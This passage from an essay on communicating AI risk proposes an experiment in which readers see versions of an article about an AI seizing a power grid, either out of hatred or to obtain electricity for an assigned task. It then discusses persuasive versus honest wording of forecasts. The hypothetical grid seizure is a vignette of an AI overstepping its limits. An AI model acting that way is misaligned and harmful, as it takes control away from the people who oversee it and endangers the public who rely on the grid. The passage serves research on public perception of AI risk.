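Neither study compared a malicious machine with a competent one that has the wrong goal, or a near date with a far one. An experiment could test both differences with four versions of a short article about an AI that seizes control of a power grid. The AI would do this out of hatred for people in two versions, and to get electricity for a task people gave it in the other two. One version in each pair would say this could happen within five years, and the other at some point in the next century. Four groups would each read one version, and a fifth would read about something else.

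The researchers would then ask readers how likely and how worrying the event seemed, and which of several safety measures deserved money. They would also invite readers to sign a real petition, and ask them whether a machine with no hostile feelings could be dangerous. Readers of the version with a hateful machine might worry more but answer "no" to the last question.

The experiment would need thousands of participants. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.1, detecting a difference of 0.1 four times out of five takes about 16 × (1.1 ÷ 0.1)², or 1,900 people on each side of a comparison. Everyone who reads one of the four articles counts towards both comparisons, so about 3,900 people across the four groups would be enough. Testing whether a near date matters more when the machine is hateful would take several times as many. The researchers should also return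 later and tell some participants that a forecaster's date had passed without incident, since a near date that persuades people today might make them trust its author less in five years.

### True and persuasive

No result from such an experiment would show which account of the danger is right. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic says that AGI is easy to talk about because Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories about it, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, take the existential danger seriously but would talk about jobs and children because people respond to those topics.

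Forecasts can also be worded for effect. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. His predicted date could still be right, but this is a reason to assess his evidence separately from his tone.

A message can also win support for the wrong remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for broader rules on AI. It might, but voters who worry about jobs may be satisfied with money for retraining. Voters who fear malicious AI may see no danger in a polite system that controls the power grid.
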